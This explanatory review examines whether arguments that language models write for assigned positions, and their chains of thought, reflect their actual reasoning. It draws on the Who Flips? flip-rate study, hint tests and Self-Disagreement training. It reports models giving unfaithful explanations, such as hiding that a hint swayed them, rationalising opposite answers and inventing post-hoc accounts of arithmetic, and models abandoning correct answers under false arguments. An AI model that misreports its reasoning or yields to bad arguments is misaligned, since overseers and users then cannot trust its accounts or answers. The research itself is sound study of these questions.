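# Whether the arguments language models write to challenge other models reflect their own reasoning

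## What an argument could reveal about the model that wrote it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Such models can answer questions and also argue for answers, often ones they would not give themselves. In some experiments, researchers have one model, the *writer*, argue for a given answer. They show the argument to the *target*, which is either a second model or the same model in a fresh session, and record whether the target changes its answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven models and about two thousand multiple-choice questions. An *assigned position* is an answer that the experimenter picks for the writer to defend, regardless of what the writer would have answered itself.

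An argument written to challenge a model can look like a sample of how its writer reasons or persuades, especially when the writer and target are the same model, which then seems to have persuaded itself.

Suppose a model is asked which of Jupiter, Mercury, Earth and Mars has the shortest day. It correctly answers Jupiter, which turns on its axis in just under ten hours, while Earth and Mars take about twenty-four. The experimenter then instructs it to defend Mercury. It argues that Mercury is the fastest of the four, since it circles the Sun in 88 Earth days while Jupiter needs almost twelve years, and that the fastest planet must have the shortest day. The facts about the orbits are true, but the conclusion does not follow. How fast a planet orbits determines the length of its year, while the length of its day depends mainly on how fast it spins. Mercury has the longest day of the four,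 about 176 Earth days from one sunrise to the next.

### Text and computation

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a function M that a computer calls again and again. S₀ is the user's input, and each call reads the whole sequence so far and appends one token:

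Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

A language model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Almost none of this computation appears in the text. When a call to the model ends, the next call has only the text and what the model can rebuild from it.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard before each reset. That person would write whatever is needed for the next interval, perhaps a partial result or a private abbreviation, and leave out most of the work. A visitor reading the board could easily misunderstand it. The paper makes the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. A program that builds each number from the earlier ones writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number feeds into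 the next, but the list does not contain the formula. Another program could add ten to each number when writing it and subtract ten when reading it. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and report the same answer.

The fact that a text can differ from the computation behind it doesn't show that any particular text does. Anthropic's researchers found both matches and mismatches in their model Claude. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, they saw internal activity for the intermediate step that its written reasoning mentioned. When Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no sign of the calculation.

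### Three kinds of rationale

A *rationale* is any text that gives reasons for an answer. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. On the planet question, the model might go through the rotation periods one at a time and settle on Jupiter. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer whether or not it describes how the model reached it.

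A *self-explanation* is a model's own account, usually written after the answer, of why it answered as it did. A model that answered "Jupiter", for example, might add that giant planets spin quickly. An account written afterwards cannot have caused the answer, so how well it reports the model's reasoning depends on whether the model has any access to its own processing. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that it does, arguing in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without information about how it produced that answer.

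In an *argument for an assigned position*, someone other than the writer chooses the conclusion. The writer of the Mercury argument was given a conclusion and produced support for it, much as a barrister does with a brief, so the argument doesn't describe how the writer reached an answer.

Most research on whether rationales are accurate concerns chains of thought and self-explanations, and it applies only partly to assigned arguments. In one fairly close case, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a hard math problem with an incorrect hint about the answer, and found that the model worked backwards to find intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number. They count this as a fault because the text looks like a derivation, but an experimenter who assigns a position has asked the model to work backwards from a conclusion. The difference between self-explanations and assigned arguments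 would shrink under a proposal by Herrewijnen and colleagues, who suggest that people treat self-explanations, too, as arguments to weigh rather than as faithful accounts of how the model reached its conclusion.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard vocabulary for these questions comes from research on interpretability, the study of how to explain what machine-learning models do. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define *plausibility* as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans" and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because any explanation leaves something out. In the experiments discussed here, the reader is often another model, so plausibility has to mean how convincing a rationale is to whoever reads it.

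They also argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. The same applies to a target model. If a target changes its answer from Jupiter to Mercury, the experimenter learns that the argument was plausible to that target, but learns nothing about whether it was faithful.

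A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. In a study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one pathway estimates the total at about 92 while a parallel one works out that the last digit must be 5, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate route. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they might have missed some carrying. But they traced the answer again in the prompt that contained the follow-up question and found the same pathways.

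An explanation can also be faithful and still mean nothing to a human reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, examines two-stage classifiers, in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The highlights are faithful by the usual standard, since the predictor provably receives no other input. But the selector could highlight commas for one class and full stops for the other, and the predictor could then base its decision on highlights that tell a human reader nothing. To test whether something similar could occur in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions of the highlights without the words. On film reviews, with one type of selector, it reached 69 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. They caution that this shows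 only that nothing prevents the predictor from using the signal, not that it did.

Neither case involves an assigned position. They show that how convincing an argument is and whether it reflects its writer's thinking are independent, so we can't infer the second from the first. The Mercury argument presents a further difficulty, because we must first say what it is supposed to be faithful to.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

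Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that predicting a person's choice, writing a sensible rationale for it and explaining it are different achievements, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A model that predicts the choice and then describes it fluently could pass many tests without having identified what led to the decision. The idea that an argument reflects its writer should be broken down in the same way, because it combines three claims that could be true or false independently.

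The *reasons claim* is that the argument states the reasons the writer's own answer is based on. Taken literally, it is false in the planet example, because the writer's answer is Jupiter and nothing that supports Mercury can be the basis for that answer. The claim can be true only where the assigned position matches what the writer would have answered anyway, and experimenters have to establish that beforehand. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues did this by asking a model each question five times and taking the most frequent answer as its stance. They discarded questions on which any model changed its stance when they paraphrased the question.

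Suppose the experimenter had assigned Jupiter and the model had argued from the planet's ten-hour rotation. Researchers could then suppress the model's internal representation of that rotation. A change in the model's answer would support the claim that the argument reflects its own reasons, and an unchanged answer would be evidence against it. If an unrelated model told to defend Jupiter produced the same argument, that would not refute the claim, but it would mean that the instruction and common knowledge are enough to explain the text.

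A weaker claim is that the Mercury argument at least reveals what inclined the writer towards Mercury before it settled on Jupiter. This can also be tested by adding a note to the question that orbits have no bearing on the length of a day. If the claim is right, the note should lower the probability that the writer gives to Mercury. But if that probability was already close to zero without the note, the writer had no inclination towards Mercury for the argument to reveal.

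The *strategy claim* is that the argument reveals the writer's *persuasive strategy*, meaning the factors that determine which points and wording it chooses to persuade its reader. The writer need not believe what it argues for this claim to be true, so the mismatch between Jupiter and Mercury does not refute it. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) used a list of ten persuasion strategies to classify explanations that models wrote, and at least two of them fit this argument. The writer offers selective evidence, since it mentions the orbits and leaves out the rotation, and it reframes the question by turning the length of a day into speed of travel. But these labels describe the text, and they would fit just as well if the writer had merely reproduced the most common association with Mercury, which is that it is fast.

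An experimenter can test whether a model selects points for their effect on the reader by varying the reader. A model that does this should drop the point about orbits and try another when told that the target is an astronomer or has already rejected that point. If it produces the same argument for every reader, and again when it has no reader to persuade, the claim that it selects points strategically loses most of its support. Success at persuasion is weak evidence for that claim. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 did well with human targets by disclosing a great deal of information, even though it had not tailored that information to what they lacked. The same approach failed against a programmed "rational" target that needed specific facts. The experimenters' instructions can also shape an argument. Nikeghbal and colleagues forbade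 hedges such as "however" and "although", which partly explains the assured tone of the arguments they collected.

The *self-persuasion claim* is that a writer's argument is especially likely to move the writer itself. Here the experimenter opens a fresh session, lets the model answer Jupiter, shows it the Mercury argument and asks again. A change to Mercury is a *flip*, a move from a correct answer to a wrong one. One flip, or a high rate of flips, is not yet evidence for the claim. A model that gives up Jupiter after 70 percent of its own arguments may be a model that gives up after 70 percent of anybody's. It may also be an unusually good writer, whose arguments work on everyone. Let F(A→B) be the share of cases in which an argument by model A flips model B. The claim then predicts, for a pair of models and the same questions, that

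F(A→A) − F(B→A) > F(A→B) − F(B→B)

The left side is the advantage that A's arguments have over B's when A is the target. The right side is the same advantage when B is the target, and subtracting it removes the effect of A's general skill. Equality or a result in the opposite direction would count against the claim.

The comparison also has to hide from the models who wrote each argument. Nikeghbal and colleagues showed models the same text with and without a note that they had written it themselves in an earlier session. The note alone raised the rate of flips in all seven models, by 7.1 percentage points on average, and would presumably do so even if it were false. A positive result in an anonymous test still would not show that the arguments reflect the writer's own reasons. The planet writer might be persuaded by its own Mercury argument because the phrasing happens to suit the way the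 model reads, even though orbital speed played no part in its answering Jupiter.

### Who relies on such arguments

The harm done by mistaking an assigned argument for its writer's own reasoning depends on how the argument is used. Tests of answer stability are least affected. Nikeghbal and colleagues use the arguments as stimuli, and the rate of flips measures the target model whether or not an argument reflects its writer's reasoning. The error arises when someone concludes that a model that flips on its own argument has exposed a contradiction in its reasoning. Debate, a proposed method of supervising capable models in which two of them argue opposite sides before a judge, relies more heavily on the arguments. The instructions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) give each debater a side and forbid it to concede, so a judge who takes a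 speech as the debater's own view may be hearing from a model that would itself have given the other answer. In multi-agent systems, where several models exchange messages to settle a task, a model that mistakes an assigned argument for another model's independent finding will give it too much weight. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite earlier research in which one adversarial participant substantially lowered the accuracy of a whole group. People can make the same mistake with more serious consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a criminal court judge who reads an explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that it reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all.

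## How a model's argument is turned into a challenge

Nikeghbal and colleagues first obtain an argument for a wrong answer, a stage they call coercion. They give the writer a multiple-choice question, name one of the wrong options and tell it to defend that option in exactly k sentences. The writer must make the strongest case it can and explain why every other option is wrong. Its first sentence must declare the assigned option correct, and later sentences may not contradict or qualify that claim. A writer that cannot do this without hedging must reply only with the words "I am weak" joined by underscores, which the researchers count as a refusal.

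They then open a fresh session, so that the target has no record of the argument, and ask the same question in the ordinary way. They show the target the argument only if it answers correctly. They introduce the argument as reasoning that supports another choice and ask what the correct answer is "given this new reasoning". The target may think in writing before each of its two answers.

Earlier experiments often challenged a model by asking "Are you sure?", which contains no argument and may change the model's answer only because the model defers to whoever is asking. Nikeghbal and colleagues leave out any statement that somebody disagrees, so that any change of answer is due more to the argument. In their main condition, they also present the argument without naming its author, which is the target model itself.

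### The answer flip rate

Their measure is the *answer flip rate*, or AFR:

AFR = Pr(final answer is wrong | first answer was correct, and the argument exists)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose an experimenter takes ten questions with four options each and requests one argument for every wrong option, thirty in all. The model answers eight questions correctly, and twenty-four of the requests concern those eight. It refuses two of these, which leaves twenty-two challenges. If it abandons its correct answer after eleven of them, the answer flip rate is 11/22, or 50 percent.

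The measure excludes refusals and the two questions that the target got wrong, since it had no correct answer to abandon. It counts every departure from the correct answer, whichever option the target moves to. Suppose that in nine of the eleven flips the target adopts the option that the argument defended, and in the other two it picks a different wrong option. The *persuasion rate*, the share of cases in which the target adopts the defended answer, is then 9/22, or about 41 percent. The argument may still have contributed to the other two flips.

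### Flip rates and refusals in seven models

The researchers drew 2,052 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test that covers 57 subjects. For each question, they asked every model to defend each of the three wrong options four times, in one, three, five and ten sentences, which makes twelve arguments per question and 24,624 requests per model. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model writes a long chain of thought before it replies. The argument is therefore the first thing the model writes, and there are no separate notes that might show how it chose its points.

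The table gives each model's flip rate on its own anonymous arguments, averaged over the four lengths. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answered correctly and wrote at least one argument for.

| Model | Answer flip rate | Requests refused | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 41.3% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 17.1% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 11.0% | 78% |
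| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 5.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 0.1% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 4.6% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 13.1% | 83% |

Flip rates differ by 80 percentage points across models, far more than any one model's rate varies with the length of the argument. Within the Qwen family, the largest model flips least. This pattern does not hold across families, since Llama-3.3-70B has about eight times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-9B but flips almost twice as often.

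Llama-3.1-8B refuses to defend a false answer more often than any other model, but it is also the model most often persuaded to accept one. GPT-5.1 refuses only about one such request in a thousand, yet it keeps its correct answer about three times in four.

Refusals are also a poor indicator of whether a model can answer the question correctly. Five of the seven models refuse more often on questions they get right, as would be expected if having the right answer led them to refuse. But the largest gap, for Qwen3.5-4B, is only 6.2 points (12.3 percent of requests on questions it gets right and 6.1 percent on those it gets wrong). Llama-3.1-8B refuses slightly more often on questions it gets wrong. A model might return the refusal marker to avoid defending a false answer, or because it cannot write ten sentences without adding a qualification.

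Models wrote arguments more readily in the subjects where they also flipped more often. Nikeghbal and colleagues suspect that the subject matter explains both patterns. A plausible opposing argument is easier to make in moral disputes, where the flip rate was 80.8 percent, than in elementary mathematics, where it was 20.9 percent.

Refusals complicate the ranking at the top of the table. On questions it answered correctly, Llama-3.1-8B refused 40.5 percent of the requests to argue for a wrong option. It flipped after 97.3 percent of the arguments it did write, which is roughly 58 percent of those requested, compared with roughly 63 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Nikeghbal and colleagues regard the 97.3 percent as a lower bound on the smaller model's instability because they tested it only on questions it could answer. But if it refused mainly where a wrong option was hard to defend, the arguments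 it wrote were unusually effective, and the figure would be too high for wrong options in general.

### What the instructions do to the text

Every argument in the collection sounds sure of itself, and a reader could easily take this for the writer's confidence. Bayes' rule shows why that would be a mistake. Let D stand for "the writer doubts the option it is defending" and N for "the argument contains no hedge". Then

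P(D | N) / P(not D | N) = [P(N | D) / P(N | not D)] × [P(D) / P(not D)]

The last factor is the reader's estimate, before seeing the text, of the odds that the writer has doubts. The bracket before it measures how much the missing hedges should change those odds. If a doubtful writer and a confident one both obey the instruction, neither hedges, so the bracket equals 1 and the odds do not change. A doubtful writer can show its doubt only by refusing, but the models refused almost as often when they did not know the right answer as when they did.

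Experimenters can also remove doubt after the writer has finished. For *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), which tests whether a model will give up a correct answer, researchers told the writer to be maximally persuasive and then deleted any self-correction it added, such as a note after an argument for Mercury that the answer is really Jupiter. This makes the challenge clearer, but it also removes the best evidence in the text of the writer's own view.

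The instructions in *Who Flips?* also require the writer to rebut every other option, so its attack on Jupiter isn't evidence that it doubted that answer. They set the opening declaration and the number of sentences. The writer chooses which facts to use and how to connect them. In the planet example, it chose to cite the orbital speed and to infer a short day from a fast orbit. Any evidence about the writer has to come from choices like these.

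### Arguments for incompatible answers

The researchers ask the same model to defend all three wrong options. After arguing for Mercury, the model would have to argue for Earth, perhaps by claiming that astronomers use its 24-hour day as the standard for measuring the others. It would then have to argue for Mars, perhaps by claiming that a planet half as wide as Earth has less far to turn. In each argument, the model must also reject the two wrong options it defends in the others.

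The three arguments cannot all give the model's reasons for its answer, because each supports a different answer and the model gives only one. When a model writes the arguments to challenge itself, none of them can give its reasons, because all three defend wrong answers and the researchers use only questions that the model has just answered correctly. A different model might get the question wrong, so one of its three arguments, but no more, could defend the answer it would have given.

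GPT-5.1 wrote nearly all of the roughly 24,600 arguments it was asked for, including those for wrong answers in elementary mathematics. The fact that a model argued for an option is therefore poor evidence that it was ever inclined to choose that option.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), models argue both for and against the same option. One prompt asks for a rationale of at most two sentences for why a given choice is a plausible answer, and another asks why a given choice is implausible. Both tell the model to argue the required side "no matter what" and say it can be as creative as it needs to be.

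People can also argue for incompatible conclusions without making anything up. A juror who leans towards acquittal can still explain what counts in favour of a conviction, and may have been partly persuaded by it. A language model gives some probability to every option, so its three arguments could draw on three real inclinations of unequal strength, even though they cannot all state the basis of its answer. Only a test on the original question, such as the added note about orbits, could show whether the model had any such inclination.

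### Training a model on its own objections

A model that never changed its mind would have a perfect answer flip rate of zero, even if it refused to correct its mistakes. Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test whether a model that starts out wrong will accept a good argument for the right answer. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, measure this too. A model *holds* when it starts out right, the challenger is wrong and the model ends on the correct answer. It *yields* when it starts out wrong, the challenger is right and the model ends on the correct answer. Abbasloo and Cheng put 327 questions to two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and challenged each answer with arguments from seventeen sources, including the model itself.

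Before any special training, Qwen3-8B held its position in 53.3 percent of the cases where it should have, and Gemma-2 9B did so in 25.1 percent. When yielding was right, Qwen3-8B yielded in 84.1 percent of cases and Gemma-2 9B in 93.2 percent. Abbasloo and Cheng attribute both sets of results to one habit, which they describe as close to unconditional surrender, rather than to openness to good arguments.

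To change this they trained the models with a method they call Self-Disagreement, in which one model plays every part:

1. The model answers a question. This first answer is the *thesis*.
2. In a separate context, the same model sees the question and the thesis but not the correct answer, and argues against the thesis. This is the *antithesis*.
3. Back in the answering role, the model reads the antithesis, rules on whether its answer is correct and then gives a final answer, the *synthesis*.
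4. A program compares the thesis, the ruling and the synthesis with the known correct answer and computes a reward.
5. After eight such exchanges on the same question, the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely and the others less so.

For an exchange in the required format, the reward is

R = βs + 0.4v + t − 0.5c − 0.5b

Here s, v and t equal 1 if the synthesis, the ruling and the thesis, respectively, are correct, and 0 otherwise. c equals 1 if the model replaced a correct thesis with a wrong final answer, and b equals 1 if the thesis was wrong, the antithesis was correct and the final answer was still wrong. The multiplier β is normally 1 but rises to 2 when both thesis and antithesis are wrong, because the model then has to produce the correct answer itself. A model that starts with a correct thesis, rejects a wrong antithesis and keeps its answer scores 1 + 0.4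 + 1 = 2.4. If it accepts the antithesis, it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Unlike an argument in *Who Flips?*, the antithesis has no assigned answer. But the model must dispute the thesis even when the reasoning appears correct, so an objection to a step does not necessarily mean that the model found a fault there. The model also does not always follow the instruction. Over 256,000 training exchanges, when the thesis was already correct, the antithesis ended on the same correct answer 43 percent of the time. A jury of three other language models judged 67 percent of the self-written antitheses substantive. They did not count general expressions of doubt or arguments that ended on the same answer as the thesis.

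After training, Qwen3-8B held its answer in 88.9 percent of cases and Gemma-2 9B in 89.5 percent. They also yielded less often, in 53.3 and 55.4 percent of cases respectively, so part of the change is reluctance to change answers. To test whether the models had also become better at telling good challenges from bad ones, Abbasloo and Cheng gave the trained and untrained versions the same first answers and challenges. Both models had improved, with the average of the holding and yielding rates rising from 68.7 to 73.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 59.0 to 76.2 percent for Gemma-2 9B.

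To test whether the content of the antithesis mattered, they replaced it in one variant with a fixed passage in which a reviewer complains of loose logic and a possible "subtle oversight" without naming any error. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the full method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy after a challenge by 5.9 points, while the variant raised it by 2.7. Content therefore seems to matter, but this comparison cannot show how much, because the variant also removes all practice in yielding to a correct antithesis. The fixed passage proposes no answer, so it can never be right, and a model trained against it earns credit only for rejecting the challenge.

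In a second variant, Abbasloo and Cheng took the antithesis from Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family. The gain was 5.1 points, about the same as when the smaller model wrote its own antithesis. This result supports their conclusion that a model can improve without outside opposition. But it gives no reason to think that self-written objections work by expressing doubts the model already had, since another model's objections did nearly as well.

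### What a flip rate assumes about the writer

Nikeghbal and colleagues call their arguments "evaluation stimuli", and the arguments don't need to be anything more for the answer flip rate to measure the target model. The same is true when the researchers pass arguments from one model to another or collect the most effective ones in a benchmark called MaxFlip.

Measuring the effect of arguments requires comparing the flip rate with the rate when no argument is given, because models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer difficult multiple-choice questions, then reconsider those on which they had disagreed, without seeing one another's answers. The copies changed 37 percent of their answers. The reported counts imply that they abandoned 452 of about 1,918 correct answers,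 a flip rate of 24 percent with no argument.

That figure is high partly because the copies disagreed on these questions, and partly because of the wording. On a set of graduate-level science questions, a neutral instruction to answer again changed 8.8 percent of answers, and an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7 percent.

*Who Flips?* has no such control. Strong models probably change fewer answers on MMLU when asked again, but repeating the question could still account for some of the 17.5 percent for Qwen3.5-35B. This matters more for comparisons between models than for comparisons of two conditions within one model, since both conditions include a repeated question. Hao and colleagues found that on disagreement questions from the same test, reconsideration alone changed 12 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers and 74 percent of Qwen3-Plus's.

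Researchers can study the effects of rationales while rejecting the assumption that they reflect their writers' reasoning. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) examines groups of language-model agents, some of them adversarial. The researchers sample each agent's action separately from the answer in its generated text, so the two can disagree. In runs where agents could see one another's rationales, the action and the answer disagreed in 27.2 percent of the honest agents' decisions. The researchers discarded the original rationale in these cases. They had the model write a new one to fit the action in 11.0 percent of the honest agents' decisions and left none in the other 16.2 percent. The paper describes the new texts as justifications after the fact and states that a generated rationale "is not evidence of the model's internal reasoning". Other agents can still react to such a text,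 and the researchers study that reaction.

The assumption becomes necessary when someone uses a flip to describe the model that wrote the argument, for instance to say that it contradicts itself. That reading treats the argument as the model's second answer, although the model was told to write it and also argued for the other wrong options. The self-attribution note in *Who Flips?* could lead the target to make the same mistake. It places the reasoning in a session "when you were asked the same question", but omits that the researchers had chosen the answer and forbidden the model to express any doubt about it.

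## Whether reasoning written before an answer tracks the computation

A chain of thought is the kind of rationale most likely to match the computation behind an answer, because the model writes it before answering, so it can influence the answer, and nobody tells the model which conclusion to reach. Many researchers assume that it does match. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

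If even chains of thought are often inaccurate accounts of a model's computation, there is less reason to treat an argument the model was assigned to make as a record of its thinking. Some of the tests also closely resemble assigned arguments, because the researcher supplies an answer before the model starts to reason.

### Hint tests

A hint test checks whether a model mentions something that changed its answer. On the planet question it would go like this:

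1. The researcher asks the question in the ordinary way. The model reasons in writing and answers Jupiter.
2. The researcher asks again in a fresh session and adds a cue, such as the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Mercury.
3. If the model now answers Mercury, the researcher keeps the case. Otherwise the researcher discards it.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought in each kept case and decides whether it acknowledges the cue.

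The score is the share of kept cases in which it does.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues ran an early test in which worked examples in the prompt biased the model towards a particular answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues write in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that the model's answers followed the bias while its reasoning gave a different explanation. In *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist takes this result to refute the simplest causal picture, in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

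In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave the test to three reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in a long chain of thought. They used MMLU questions, and a judge passed a response only if it suggested that the model would have chosen differently without the cue, so repeating the professor's opinion was not enough. The table shows how often the models passed, and its last column gives the best score by any model without such training.

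| Cue | Qwen (QwQ-32B) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1, passed only 7 percent of the time when the cue was the professor's opinion. Every model scored close to zero when the cue was a user who doubted the answer and asked "Are you sure?"

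The third cue resembles the challenge in *Who Flips?* because a long argument in the prompt leads the model to choose a different option. Even the best reasoning model acknowledged the argument's influence in fewer than half of these cases, so experimenters cannot rely on a target model to report why it flipped. The fourth cue resembles self-attribution because it presents an answer as the model's own, and the models acknowledged this cue even less often.

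In some of the kept cases, the model may have switched to the cued option by chance. Chua and Evans found that randomness and small changes of wording led models to switch answers about 1 to 5 percent of the time, compared with roughly 10 to 30 percent for reasoning models given a cue. A model that switched by chance would be right not to mention the cue. Such cases could lower the scores somewhat, but they could hardly explain a score of 2 percent.

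In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues also found low rates. They added hints to standard reasoning tests, and models revealed that they had used the hints in fewer than 20 percent of samples, according to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

Training may be part of the reason. Developers often train ordinary chat models with a reward model, which scores whole responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Chua and Evans suspect that reward models penalise responses which acknowledge that the model gave up its own answer for a professor's. When they used GPT-4o to score responses, it gave higher marks to those that left the cue out. This evidence is indirect, since they had no access to the reward models that developers actually used. But it suggests a pressure that would also affect assigned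 arguments, because this training rewards text for how it reads, regardless of how the model produced it.

A hint test can examine only the cases in which the hint works. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67 to 76 percent of cases, and many did not mention the cue in those cases either. Newer models may follow hints less often. A LessWrong post on hint-based evaluations quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 used the clues much less than earlier models, which made the test less informative. The post argues, however, that such tests still mostly work.

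### What it means when the hint is missing

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a hint test does not distinguish an incomplete account from a false one, since every chain of thought has to leave out some of what influenced the answer. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80 percent of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint. They then applied other tests to the same chains.

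In one study, researchers trained the model to forget a single step of its written reasoning, then had it answer the question again without writing any reasoning. They counted the chain as faithful if forgetting at least one of its steps changed the answer. At least half of the chains they could examine from Llama-3.2-3B passed, while Gemma-3-4B did consistently worse. The criterion is generous because a chain can contain one influential step and still omit the factor that decided the answer.

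Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each hinted question and estimated how likely it is that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. The estimate reached almost 90 percent for Gemma when the hint was the professor's opinion and k was 16, but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. It hardly rose as k increased when the hints were black squares or metadata. They take the rise as a sign that much of the omission is incompleteness, because they would expect a genuinely unfaithful model to leave the hint out however many responses they sampled.

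The arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion. If a model mentions the hint with probability p in each response, and the responses are independent, then

P(at least one mention in k responses) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.13 and k = 16, this comes to 0.89. A model that omits the hint about seven times in eight would therefore produce a figure close to Gemma's. The experiment shows that the model can mention the hint, but the chance that any single chain of thought mentions it is still 0.13.

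Zaman and Srivastava found that part of a hint's effect on an answer can pass through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect that passes through the reasoning from the effect that bypasses it. On the planet question, for example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to focus on Mercury's speed without mentioning the professor, and the sentences about speed might then lead it to answer Mercury. In that case, the reasoning would help cause the answer but mislead readers about where the answer came from.

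### Opposite questions without a hint

Hints are artificial and might themselves create the problem, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same behaviour in plain questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one correct answer is yes and the other is no. Each model answered every question ten times, with written reasoning.

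One pair of questions compared the locations of the Ajay River, in India, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts and reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes, but it answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example printed in the paper, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. In other pairs, models changed the facts, for instance by giving the same film two release dates, each of which supported the answer given with it.

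Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other, leaned towards yes or no across the whole group of similar questions, and made its errors in the direction of that lean. GPT-4o-mini met these conditions on 13.49 percent of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04 percent (two pairs).

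The low rates for reasoning models are encouraging, but they don't show that the reasoning is otherwise faithful. A model that answers both questions correctly passes this test even if its reasoning played no part in the answers. The cause of the failures is also uncertain, because the order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls, and it might then reason faithfully from those facts to the wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias toward one answer in the model's internal activity before it began to reason, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

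Unlike the writers in *Who Flips?*, these models produced coherent support for incompatible answers without any instruction to do so.

### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

A more direct approach is to alter the chain of thought. If the model relies on the text, changing the text should sometimes change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tried this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. They also reworded the reasoning or replaced it with rows of dots.

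The results depended heavily on the task. On algebra word problems, the answer given after the full reasoning differed from the answer given with no reasoning in more than 60 percent of cases. On three school science tests, the two answers differed in fewer than 10 percent. Results on MMLU, the source of the questions in *Who Flips?*, were closer to those on the science tests. There, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer in roughly 12 percent of cases, averaged over the cutoff points, and inserting a mistake changed it in roughly 21 percent.

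The reworded reasoning led to about the same accuracy as the original, so the original wording probably did not contain hidden useful information. The dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit of a chain of thought comes from its content and not just from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

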